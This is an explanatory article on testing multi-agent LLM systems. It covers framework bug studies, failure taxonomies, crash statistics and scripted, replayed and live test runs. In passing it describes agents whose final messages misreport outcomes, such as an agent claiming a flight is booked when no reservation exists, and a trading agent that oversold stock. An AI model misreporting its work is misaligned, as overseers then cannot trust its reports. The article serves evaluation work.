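# Testing the reliability of multi-agent LLM systems: failures of autonomous orchestration

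## What orchestration software does and how its failures are classified

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several software agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), divide a task and exchange messages until one of them delivers a result. A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, and on its own it can only return text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an LLM agent as such a model combined with software scaffolding (tools, communication protocols and a memory for earlier steps) that lets it act. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* similarly lists a model, tools and instructions as the parts of an agent.

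An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the history so far, then outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the history, which the model reads on the next pass.

Organisations use several agents when parts of a job need different instructions, tools or access rights. When a company hires someone, for instance, an HR agent may have to coordinate with an IT agent that opens accounts and a finance agent that sets up payroll. Interactions between agents cause failures that tests of each agent alone will miss. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. It would pass a test on its own because it responded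 correctly to the input it received.

Orchestration is the logic that determines which agents act, in what order and with what information, and when the run ends. Developers can write this logic themselves or use an agentic framework, a software library that provides it and connects agents to models and tools. Examples include AutoGen, CrewAI, LangGraph and SmolAgents.

### What a framework does during a run

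In a constructed example used from here on, five agents answer a question that needs two facts, such as which of two bridges opened first. A planner assigns one bridge to each of two searchers, which work in parallel. A verifier checks both results, and a writer then answers the user once. The run may use at most 12 messages, counting every message from one agent to another or to the user. A run without problems takes six: two assignments, two results, one message from verifier to writer, and the answer. If the verifier rejects a result, it sends the result back to the searcher, which replies. Each repair adds two messages, so the limit allows three repairs.

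The framework decides when each agent runs and what context it receives. It starts both searchers after the planner has finished, and starts the verifier once both have reported. The verifier needs the original question as well as the two results so that it can check the results against the question. When a searcher's model outputs a request for a web search, the framework parses the request, runs the search and adds the result to the model's context.

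The orchestration software also keeps track of state, including which results have arrived and how many messages the team has used. It stops the run when the writer has answered or the twelfth message has been sent. The models can't enforce any of this. If the second searcher never starts, the verifier's model receives a history with only one result, and whether it flags the missing result depends on its instructions and on chance.

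### Fixed pipelines and autonomous orchestration

In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. A step may call a language model, but the model's output does not change which step comes next. *Building effective agents* (Anthropic, 2024) calls such systems workflows and uses "agents" only for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. In autonomous orchestration, model outputs help to choose the next step while the program runs. In one common pattern, a central model splits up the task, assigns the pieces to worker models and combines their results. This pattern suits tasks whose pieces can't be listed in advance, such as a code change that may affect an unknown number of files.

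Many systems mix the two. In the bridge example, the programmer has specified that the writer runs after the verifier, but the verifier's output determines whether a searcher has to try again. Because a run can take several acceptable paths, tests of step order should check rules that all of those paths satisfy, rather than compare the run with one expected list of steps.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) describes older LLM libraries as stateless intermediaries that built prompts and wrapped calls to models, while developers managed conversation state and multi-step workflows by hand. Current frameworks run the loop themselves and hold state across steps, so whether an application behaves correctly now depends heavily on coordination code that its developers did not write and may never have read. Anthropic warns that frameworks can obscure the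 underlying prompts and responses, and reports that wrong assumptions about how frameworks work internally are a common source of error among its customers.

Running stages in a fixed order does not by itself make a system reliable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which a sequential pipeline produced a confident probability even though its later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The stages ran in the correct order, but the design did not assign any of them to check earlier work.

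### Five layers

Zhang and colleagues studied 409 fixed bugs in AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and SmolAgents and divided the frameworks' code into five layers. The table shows what each layer contains and a bug from their study that fits its definition.

| Layer | What it contains | A recorded bug that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The execution loop, communication between agents, start-up and shutdown, monitoring | AutoGen's log of a model call left out the tools available to the model |
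| Action | Tools, code executors, delegation to other agents | SmolAgents' Python executor crashed on chained assignments |
| Knowledge | Memory stores, retrievers, the formats in which data passes between parts | LangChain's stored chat history lost the details of tool calls |
| Intelligence | Models, adapters to each provider's interface, prompts, parsers of model output | LangChain failed to merge the fragments of a tool call from the model Qwen3 when later fragments lacked a name and identifier |
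| Orchestration | Agents, tasks, topology (who passes information to whom), routing, planning, termination | AutoGen mishandled loops in a workflow, so that no agent started and the run ended early |

The division helps because the same symptom can start in any layer. Suppose the writer in the bridge example bases its answer on only one search result. The router may have released the verifier too soon (orchestration), the parser may have dropped one of the planner's two assignments (intelligence), the memory store may have lost a result (knowledge), one search tool may have failed (action), or a delayed message between agents may have arrived after the verifier had finished (infrastructure). The final answer looks the same in all five cases, so a tester has to see what passed between the layers to tell them apart.

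### Three levels, and who can repair what

Assigning a defect to a layer of the framework assumes that the defect is in the framework. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels to determine whether it is.

A framework-level bug is a defect in the framework's own source code, so it exists however capable the model is. In SmolAgents, for example, the built-in prompt told a manager agent to delegate work with an argument named "request", but the code expected "task", so the manager failed to delegate. This looks to users like the mistake of a weak model, but any model that followed the prompt would have made a faulty call. A lasting fix has to come from the framework's maintainers, though a team that builds on the framework can upgrade, patch its own copy or avoid the feature.

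Application-level bugs arise when developers misuse a framework's functions or make errors in their own logic. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,268 posts and code snippets about such bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums, excluding GitHub repositories that belonged to the frameworks' makers. Its categories include conditions that test the wrong variable. In the bridge example, the developer's code might check twice for the first searcher's result and never for the second's. The developer can correct that line without waiting for anyone else.

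The boundary is less clear than the definitions imply, because a problem that looks like a mistake in the application sometimes comes from someone else's code. Islam and colleagues attribute 10.8% of the bugs in their Stack Overflow sample to limitations of a library or interface, such as a missing capability or a service outage, which users typically cannot control.

In a task-level failure, the code works as intended but the run misses its goal, usually because of a model's decision. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and, with six expert annotators, built a taxonomy of failures called MAST. In one of their cases, an agent in charge of a phone did not pass on the required username format. The code in that case needs no correction, but the agents' designers can reword the instructions,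 divide the roles differently, add a check or change the model, and then measure whether the failure has become rarer.

The runs behind that evidence used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old, so the kinds of failure probably carry over to newer models better than their frequency does. The agents in each system also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST categories, such as loss of conversation history and repetition of steps, do not arise in the same form when each agent has its own private context.

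Assigning a failure to the wrong level sends the repair to the wrong people. In one SmolAgents case, a user's prompt asked a manager agent to launch two web searches in parallel, and the manager returned its answer before it had collected both results. The developers fixed this in the framework's core code, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a framework-level bug, but it could easily be mistaken for a model error and lead someone to rewrite the prompt. In CrewAI, users who had chosen a model from a provider other than OpenAI got an authentication error as soon as they switched on planning. The framework silently called OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for the planning step, and its documentation did not mention that this required an OpenAI key, so the error looked like a user's mistake with a password or key.

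### Faults, failures and the rules for judging a run

In testing, a fault is a static defect in code or configuration, and a failure is incorrect behaviour observable from outside. A fault can exist for a long time before it causes a failure. For instance, an AutoGen workflow handled its first query but stopped immediately on the next because it had kept state from the earlier run. A test with a single query would have produced no failure, even though the fault was present.

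A tester needs a trace to judge more than the end of a run. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, model calls, tool calls and state changes. The tester also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is correct. The two easiest oracles to apply check that the program did not crash and that the final answer is right, but both are weak for orchestration.

Many orchestration faults raise no error, so the absence of a crash is weak evidence that a system worked correctly. One LangChain user set an option to run a model on four GPUs, but the setting had no effect and all the computation ran on the CPU. Zhang and colleagues call this symptom "User Configuration Ignored". They list it with two others that earlier work on LLM libraries had not treated as separate categories: unexpected execution sequences, in which steps depart from the intended order, and incomplete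 or incorrect traces. All three are failures of the process and can occur in a run that finishes normally.

A faulty run can also produce the right answer. Suppose the framework ignores the 12-message limit in the bridge example. A run that needs eight messages will finish without a crash and with the correct bridge, and the missing limit will show only when the verifier keeps rejecting results. Or suppose the writer answers before the second searcher has reported. The writer's model may produce the bridge's date from its training data, or it may guess, and with two bridges a guess is right half the time. A test that checks only the answer would pass this run even though no agent had checked the second fact.

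The oracle can also indicate an orchestration failure when there was none. If a searcher finds a web page with the wrong date and the verifier's model accepts it, the answer is wrong even though the orchestration worked correctly. A tester who counts this as an orchestration failure will look for a fault in the orchestration software that does not exist.

An agent's last message may also be wrong about what happened. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on evaluating agents therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Checks on the outcome have to cover what the task requires, but they often cover less. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program, written by a team of agents, that passed a compilation check but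 did not follow the rules of chess.

With a trace, a stricter oracle can check whether both searchers reported before the verifier began and whether the writer answered only once. The check can still be wrong if the trace is faulty, like the AutoGen log that left out the available tools. Weak oracles have also affected which failures researchers know about. Zhang and colleagues drew their bugs from resolved reports on GitHub, where the frameworks' developers track defects, and acknowledge that this sample excludes silent and unreported failures. Crashes are probably overrepresented in the public record, because somebody has to notice a failure before reporting it.

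## Which failures have been recorded, and how often

Researchers have recorded failures of multi-agent systems from bug reports, which show where a framework's code is defective, and from traces of whole runs, which show how a team of agents went wrong, whether or not any code was defective. Neither source gives the probability that a particular system will fail, because nobody counts the successful runs behind each bug report, and a collection of traces reflects the tasks and models the researchers chose. The records are more useful for learning which kinds of failure exist and which ones ordinary tests are likely to miss.

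### 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks

Zhang and colleagues collected closed GitHub reports that were labelled as bugs, marked "completed" and linked to a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. By their cutoff date of 11 August 2025 they had 820 candidates, 419 of them from LangChain. To stop one framework from dominating, they kept a random 100 of the LangChain reports and all the candidates from the other four frameworks. They read the resulting 501 reports by hand and removed duplicates, reports that described several bugs, and reports whose fixes touched only peripheral tools or test code. Of the 409 bugs that remained, 146 came from AutoGen, 88 from LangChain, 81 from SmolAgents, 77 from CrewAI and 17 from LangGraph.

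One author drafted the categories, and two authors then labelled the bugs independently in 11 batches, discussing their disagreements after each batch. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.68 in the first round and stayed above 0.89 from the second round on. The labels are therefore consistent within the study, though another team could still define the categories differently.

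| Symptom | What the label covers | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | An exception, with an error message or stack trace | 222 | 54.3% |
| Initialization failure | The framework does not install, import or start | 47 | 11.5% |
| Unexpected output | A wrong response, agent decision, tool result or export | 41 | 10.0% |
| Unexpected intermediate state | A wrong internal value, usually seen in logs or code, with no reported consequence | 29 | 7.1% |
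| Unexpected execution sequence | Wrong order, early exit, continuing too long, missing tool calls | 20 | 4.9% |
| User configuration ignored | A setting has no effect and raises no error | 14 | 3.4% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | Logs with missing or badly formatted content | 12 | 2.9% |
| Performance anomaly | Slow execution or a hang | 9 | 2.2% |
| Others | Rare problems, such as broken documentation links | 15 | 3.7% |

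Crashes and start-up failures account for 269 bugs, or 66%. A test that installs the framework, starts it and runs a few tasks with the intended models and tools has a fair chance of exposing such bugs, and it needs no elaborate oracle. The same test could easily miss a wrong order, an ignored setting or an incomplete trace, three symptoms that account for 46 bugs, or 11%. All three appeared in AutoGen, CrewAI, SmolAgents and the combined group of LangChain and LangGraph, which Zhang and colleagues count together because LangGraph builds on LangChain's components.

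General programming faults caused 212 of the bugs (52%), most often because developers had not written code to handle a particular case, such as PowerShell scripts in AutoGen. Agent-specific faults caused 88 (22%). In 48 of these, the framework's code was incompatible with a model or the service that provides it, usually because of the format of requests or responses. In another 24, the framework mishandled the information that shapes an agent's behaviour, such as the conversation history or the list of tools. The remaining 16 were orchestration faults, meaning errors in routing, termination or the coordination of components. Of the other bugs, documentation accounted for 51, dependencies and environments for 47, and misuse by users for 11.

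The figure of 16 counts only one type of mistake, so it understates the number of bugs in orchestration code. When Zhang and colleagues classified the same bugs by the part of the framework that needed the fix, the orchestration layer had 82 (20%), second only to the intelligence layer with 101 (25%). Comparing the wrong variable in a router, for example, is a general programming fault in the orchestration layer, so it counts toward the 82 but not the 16. Of the 20 bugs that disturbed the order of execution, 12 were in the orchestration layer and 8 were elsewhere, so a tester who reviews only the routing code would miss some causes of wrong order.

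The study also records how often developers added a test when they fixed a bug.

| Layer | Bugs | Fixes with a test | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 101 | 47 | 47% |
| Orchestration | 82 | 54 | 66% |
| Action | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| Knowledge | 56 | 25 | 45% |
| Infrastructure | 54 | 17 | 31% |

The other 54 bugs concerned documentation, and none of their fixes came with a test. Zhang and colleagues highlight the intelligence layer, which had the most bugs but tests for fewer than half of the fixes. They suspect that developers lack good tools for imitating model services in tests. An even smaller share of infrastructure fixes came with tests, although that layer contains the execution loop and the monitoring code and had six of the 12 trace bugs. Developers often repaired this code without adding a test, which matters to anyone who judges runs by the framework's own traces.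 The percentages count only tests added with a fix, so they show where an old bug could return unnoticed but do not measure how well each layer is tested overall.

### Whether bugs recur in other frameworks

A tester may be using a framework that the study didn't cover, or one that has changed considerably since 2025. Zhang and colleagues used two methods to examine how far their findings generalize.

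They first compared the frameworks' bug distributions using Jensen–Shannon similarity. For each pair of frameworks, this measure averages their shares of bugs in each category and calculates how far each framework lies from that average. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Similarity is 1 − √JSD, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no bug categories in common. Similarity was 0.76–0.86 for symptoms, 0.80–0.88 for root causes and 0.62–0.81 for layers. The frameworks differed most by layer, largely because so many of LangChain's bugs were in the knowledge layer.

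These values mainly reflect the common categories. Crashes made up 44% of the bugs in CrewAI and 69% in SmolAgents, and in every framework they far outnumbered sequence, configuration and trace bugs. One framework could therefore ignore settings several times as often as another, and the two could still look similar on this measure.

The second, more direct approach was to look for each of 35 bugs in the other four frameworks. The team searched for an existing report of an equivalent bug and, if they found none, rewrote the triggering code for the other framework. If that failed too, they looked for a variant, meaning a report with the same pattern of failure in a different component or context. Sixteen of the 35 bugs (46%) recurred in at least one other framework. These 16 bugs had 29 matches: four existing reports, 11 successful adaptations and 14 variants.

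The 46% probably overstates how often bugs recur in general. For part of the sample, the team favoured bugs in features that all the frameworks share, such as messages and saved state, and the figure includes variants, which are only loose matches. The 11 adaptations are stronger evidence, because the team triggered them in the newest versions available and reported them. Maintainers or other contributors acknowledged all 11. One was fixed, community members reproduced or proposed fixes for six, and maintainers treated the other four as limits of the design or pointed to a different solution. Bug reports for one framework are therefore an easy source of test ideas for another, especially reports about messages, models or saved state.

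### Why crash figures range from 5.5% to 54%

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, collected 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, dating from January 2023 to March 2026. For their main analysis of symptoms, they drew 250 reports at random from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. They labelled 5.5% of this sample as crashes and 76% as "incorrect functionality". These figures suggest that checking for crashes would find few of the bugs, while the 409-bug study suggests that it would find more than half.

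Much of the gap probably comes from how each team defines a crash. Zhang and colleagues count any exception with an error message or stack trace as a "crash or error". Zhu and colleagues count a crash only if the program fails to start, ends unexpectedly or becomes unable to perform its core functions. Suppose a search tool in the bridge example raises an exception, the framework logs it, and the run continues with one search result. This is a crash or error under the first definition, but would more naturally count as incorrect functionality under the second, because the program kept running.

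The samples differ too. Zhang and colleagues kept only bugs that developers had fixed in a framework's core code. Zhu and colleagues included both open and closed reports, and counted failures from users misusing an interface (13.6% of the sample) or from configurations that did not meet the framework's requirements (18.9%). Bugs with a stack trace are easier to reproduce and fix, so requiring a fix probably raises the share of crashes. Symptoms were also harder to label consistently in the larger study, where five annotators reached an agreement of 0.60 before discussion, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people.

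The published figures don't show how much of the gap each difference explains. To find out, someone would have to label the same set of reports under both definitions. In an earlier study of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, which Zhang and colleagues use as their baseline, the share of crashes was 31.8%, so the share seems to depend heavily on who labels the reports and which reports they choose.

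For the same reason, two of Zhu and colleagues' conclusions need caution. They describe bugs in agent frameworks as often being silent failures, but they count any observable mismatch between expected and actual behaviour as incorrect functionality, even one that comes with an error message. The 76% therefore does not measure how many failures were silent. They also contrast the 5.5% of bugs that appeared as crashes in their study with the 51.4% in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, the libraries used to build and train neural networks. But Zhang and colleagues found 54% for agent frameworks, which is close to the deep-learning figure, so the apparent fall in crashes may come largely from differences in how the studies labelled and sampled bugs.

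The studies report more similar rates for ignored settings. Zhu and colleagues have a separate category for inputs and configuration changes that a framework accepts without responding or reporting an error. This category made up 3.7% of their sample, while ignored configurations made up 3.4% of the 409 fixed bugs. A team that keeps its own failure log can avoid the definitional problem by recording separately whether an error appeared and whether the run ended.

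### What traces of whole runs add

Bug reports leave out runs that failed because of a model's decisions. Cemri and colleagues studied those runs for MAST, the taxonomy introduced in the previous section. The published MAST dataset has 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Human annotators developed the categories on about 150 runs and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. A language model then used these categories to label the whole dataset, after a check in which its labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.77.

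MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues account for 44.2% of the labelled failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of failures rather than runs, and one run can contribute several. In an earlier version, based on just over 200 runs, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, as reproduced in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Differences of a few percentage points between categories are therefore a poor basis for deciding what to test.

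Three of the 14 modes, which together make up about a third of the labelled failures, involve repeating steps or stopping at the wrong time. Step repetition, in which agents needlessly redo completed steps, is the most common mode, at 15.7% of failures. Agents failed to recognise that they should stop in 12.4%, and stopped too early in 6.2%. In the bridge example, the verifier might keep asking for another search after both dates have been confirmed, or the writer might answer with only one date. Unexpected sequences account for 5% of fixed bugs, so a tester who looked only at those bugs would probably give order and stopping too low a priority. Shares of fixed bugs and shares of labelled failures cannot be compared directly, but the traces show that agents can stop at the wrong time even when the framework has no defect.

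The rates are out of date, since the runs used models released between 2023 and 2025. The repairs that Cemri and colleagues tried may remain more relevant, because they changed the system around the model. They tested these repairs on ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles of a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same underlying model. A structural change that added a check of the program against the task's high-level objective raised it by 15.6 points. Both gains show that a team's design affects its results independently of the model. Many failures remained, however, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that most of the problems need more sophisticated solutions.

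Labels assigned by a language model also deserve some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) presents a suite for testing and observing multi-agent systems. In one of its experiments, three additional models judged why runs had failed, based on each system's final response and the correct answer. They disagreed about the detailed causes even with identical inputs and definitions. The annotator for MAST had an easier task in one respect, because it could read the whole trace, but the exact ranking of neighbouring failure modes could still change with a different annotator.

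### Which failures decide the outcome

A failure can be frequent without being harmful. To find out which failures matter, researchers have to check whether they also occur in successful runs.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in IT systems. The tasks came from ITBench, a benchmark for IT automation. They compared three models by mean recall (roughly the share of correct causes the agent found) and by the number of different failure modes in each failed run.

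| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The weaker models failed in more ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what went wrong first. Step repetition, the most common failure in MAST, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. In this kind of work, an agent has good reason to repeat a query, for instance to check whether a service has recovered. A test that rejects every repeated step would therefore fail many good runs, so tests should look for repetition that adds no new information or exceeds a limit.

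Incorrect verification, in which the agent checks its work badly and accepts a wrong result, distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. How strongly it indicates failure therefore depends on the model. Its presence in successful runs may be why Sebin and colleagues list it as fatal in one part of their article and recoverable in another.

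Termination failures mattered most for Kimi-K2, which often stopped just before solving a problem or carried on indefinitely. Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers put stop conditions and loop detection in code outside the model and require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before a run can end. They report that such structural changes brought improvements of up to 53% in earlier work, but give no baseline.

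Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of agents that debate. Each agent answered the same question, read the others' answers and could revise its own over several rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round. The researchers built a taxonomy of failures from these 3,211 debates, mostly with the help of language models, and checked the automatic labels against human annotations of 200 debates.

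Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus or decision-making in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, because a debate that still has the wrong answer after several rounds has failed to correct it. In a more informative comparison, a model labelled errors without knowing whether each debate had succeeded, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates.

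| Error | In successful debates | In failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but premature agreement and persistent misreading of the question were much more common in failed ones. This suggests that a tester could plant a wrong answer early in a discussion and see whether the agents correct it, since waiting for a first mistake reveals little about the outcome.

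Teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. A retrieval tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Pitre and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized open models and did not study teams that work mainly through files, tools or shared memory. Their results apply to discussion among agents, and only with caution to a pipeline like the one in the bridge example, whose searchers never see each other's work.

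### What is new about these failures

Unexpected sequences, ignored configurations and incorrect traces are new categories in studies of LLM software, but the problems are older than language models. Workflow engines could already start a step before its inputs were ready, and programs running on several machines could receive messages late or in the wrong order. One of the 409 bugs was a similar ordering error in AutoGen, where the code did not wait for a write to finish, so later writes could finish before it.

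Zhu and colleagues found that inputs or settings that had no effect and raised no error made up 3.7% of bugs in agent frameworks and 3.1% in deep-learning frameworks. The difference is too small to support a claim that this kind of failure is new. Failures that arise between correct components are also old. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to accidents caused by interactions among controllers even though every component worked as designed.

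Several of the failures can occur with a single agent. Each run in the IBM–Berkeley study used only one agent, yet annotators found failure modes from MAST's category of inter-agent misalignment. One of these, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, appeared in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs.

Language models do change how these older problems arise and how a tester can recognise them.

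| Recorded failure | Older counterpart | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the wrong order | Race conditions and missing dependencies between steps | The model may choose the next step, so several orders can be correct |
| Stopping too early or too late | Wrong exit conditions and endless loops | The model may judge for itself whether the task is complete |
| Ignored setting | Options that a program accepts but never uses | Varying output can hide the fact that a setting had no effect |
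| Incomplete trace | Missing log entries | A decision may be impossible to explain without the exact context the model received |
| Lost or outdated state | Lost messages and stale data | The model can fill the gap with a plausible invention instead of failing |
| Malformed tool call | Invalid input from another program | The same request can produce valid output once and malformed output the next time |
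| Premature consensus | Redundant components that share the same defect | Agents can persuade one another to give up a correct answer |

Race detectors, checks on exit conditions and tests of saved state remain useful, and a team can apply them without special knowledge of language models. They are not enough where the model's output becomes part of the control logic. In the sample studied by Zhu and colleagues, 9.4% of bugs arose because a framework could not parse what a model had returned. The study of deep-learning frameworks had no separate category for this cause. Prompts also become part of the program, as in the SmolAgents delegation bug, and an ordinary code analyser is not designed to flag a wrong sentence in a prompt.

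Some failures appear only when agents work for different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* calls a failure mode "native" if it can arise only with separate principals (the parties agents act for), private state or a physical sandbox. None of these modes has a counterpart among the 14 in MAST, so testing against MAST alone could miss failures in agents that cross organisational boundaries.

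### Choosing what to test first

The 409 fixed bugs leave out silent and unreported failures, so the bug counts can't be used directly to set priorities. If half of all crash faults were recorded but only one in 20 ignored settings was, the 222 recorded crashes would represent 444 faults, and the 14 recorded ignored settings would represent 280. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the low count for ignored settings does not show that the risk is low.

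Traces have fewer of these gaps, because researchers can examine runs that nobody complained about. *MAESTRO* notes that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. A team that has run its system for some time may learn more from a sample of apparently successful traces than from another search through public bug reports.

Start-up and crash checks should still come first because they take little effort and would catch many known bugs. The trace should be checked next. It has the fewest recorded bugs of the three process symptoms, but checks on order and settings will often depend on it. If the log omits a message from the second searcher in the bridge example, a correct run looks like one in which that searcher never reported.

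After that, the possible damage is a better guide to what to test next than the number of recorded bugs. In the bridge team, an ignored message limit could let a disagreement between verifier and searcher run up costs indefinitely, while an ignored setting for log colour would harm nobody. Rules about when the run may stop are worth testing early in almost any system, since both the bug reports and the traces contain violations of them. The connection to the model needs retesting whenever a team changes model or provider, because the intelligence layer has the most recorded bugs.

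## Setting up test runs: scripted models and complete traces

When a run of the bridge team fails, the cause may be a fault in the orchestration code or a poor decision by one of the models. Repeating the task often doesn't show which, because the models may respond differently the second time. A tester can instead replace the models' responses with fixed, valid ones. If the run still fails, the tester can rule out the models and look for the fault in the code.

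| Kind of run | Source of the model's responses | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The test's author writes them | Faults in routing, limits, parsing and error handling, including rare cases | Prompts that a real model misreads, and responses the author did not think of |
| Replay | An earlier run | The return of a known failure after a change to the code | The effects of a changed prompt or model |
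| Live | A real model, called during the test | Prompts that don't work, and requests that a provider rejects | Rare paths, and whether the code or the model caused a failure |

### Scripted models

A scripted model returns prepared responses in place of a real model's output. For the bridge team, the script contains the planner's two assignments in one response, a search request and a report for each searcher, the verifier's approval and the writer's answer. That makes seven model calls, because each searcher's model runs once to request a search and again to report the result. The search tool should also return fixed results, so that changes on the web can't alter the run.

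The script needs a separate list of responses for each agent. The two searchers work in parallel, so a single list handed out in the order requests arrive could give one searcher the other's response. The test would then fail even though the framework worked correctly.

Scripts make rare situations easy to produce. If the scripted verifier rejects every result, the run should stop at the twelfth message, after two assignments, two results and four rounds of rejection and reply. With a live verifier, hundreds of runs might end in approval without coming near the twelve-message limit. Scripted runs are also fast and have no model fees, so a team can repeat them after every code change.

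The main weakness of scripted models is that their responses do not depend on the prompt. In the SmolAgents delegation bug, for example, a scripted manager that used the correct argument name would have hidden the faulty prompt. The scripted model should therefore save every request it receives, and the test should check that each request contains the right instructions, history and tools.

A script also has to follow the rules the surrounding code relies on. For example, a tool result must carry the identifier of the call that requested it. If a scripted response breaks such a rule, the run may stop at an early check and never reach the routing code the test was meant to exercise.

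This may help explain why stand-ins alone do not guarantee thorough tests. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code that depends on model output ran during the developers' own tests of ten open-source agent systems. All ten projects used stand-ins extensively, but their tests ran only 44% of those lines on average, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent, a research tool, to 93% for the coding agent Kimi Code.

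Xiong and colleagues link Kimi Code's result to reusable test helpers that build responses with all the required fields, produce valid sequences of calls and run local servers that imitate a model provider. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with 57% coverage, also had many stand-ins, but its developers built them in a more ad hoc way. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from inspecting two projects that differ in other ways, including that Kimi Code is a single-agent system about a fifth the size of OpenClaw.

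### Replaying recorded responses

In a replay, the test uses responses saved from an earlier run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the model calls, tool calls and routing decisions a developer has marked. The tool numbers repeated steps, so the third call to an agent receives the third saved response. A developer can replay every step or use what the paper calls cut-point replay, which runs some steps live with new code and takes the rest from the recording.

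The steps that run live determine what a test can detect. In one of the six incidents in the tool's benchmark, a trading agent mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell about $1,000. The fix added a limit to the trading tool. If a test replays the trading tool's result as well as the model's responses, the trading tool's code never runs, and the unsafe sale appears with or without the limit. The corrected code therefore failed the tests that replayed every step in all six incidents. When the tests ran the affected tool live, the faulty code failed and the corrected code passed every time.

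Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see which ones the tests would detect. Tests with a live tool detected 51, and full replay detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 could not have been detected with those recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or still led to the same decision. Each recording tests only one input, so a team needs several to cover a tool properly.

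A more serious gap for orchestration is that Chronicle doesn't check the order of different steps during replay, although it raises an error if a step runs more or fewer times than in the recording. If a faulty router starts the verifier before the second searcher has reported, the check still passes because each agent runs once. Chawla and Koul say that an order-sensitive check would take little work to add. Chronicle also can't capture parallel tool calls. The benchmark's incidents are three-step runs with simulated models and no loops, retries or routing between agents. The results support replay as a way to test a fix to a tool, but they don't yet show how well it works for a team of agents.

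Chronicle selects saved responses by the step's name and number. If a developer rewords the verifier's instructions, the new prompt would therefore receive the response to the old one, and the test could pass without testing the change. A replay tool should compare each new request with the recorded one and flag any difference, so the developer can decide whether to make a new recording.

To test a new prompt or model, a team can instead run the model live with recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for comparing a new model's conclusions with the old model's on a batch of past investigations. The method works only while the live model requests tool calls that are in the recording.

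"Replay" means different things in different tools, so a tester should find out which code runs during a replay. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with five replay modes, only two of which rerun the recorded program. The recorder's "exact" mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact replay, and its "semantic" mode compares the text of responses without judging their meaning.

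### Live models

Only a live run can show whether the prompts lead a real model to do what the designer intended. Live runs are best left until the scripted tests pass, because many faults in the code will then be gone and the remaining failures will be easier to interpret.

Some developers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This reduces variation but, as Chawla and Koul point out, does not make output exactly reproducible. Providers also update hosted models, so a live test can start to fail without any change to the team's code. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence. A later section discusses how many runs a tester needs.

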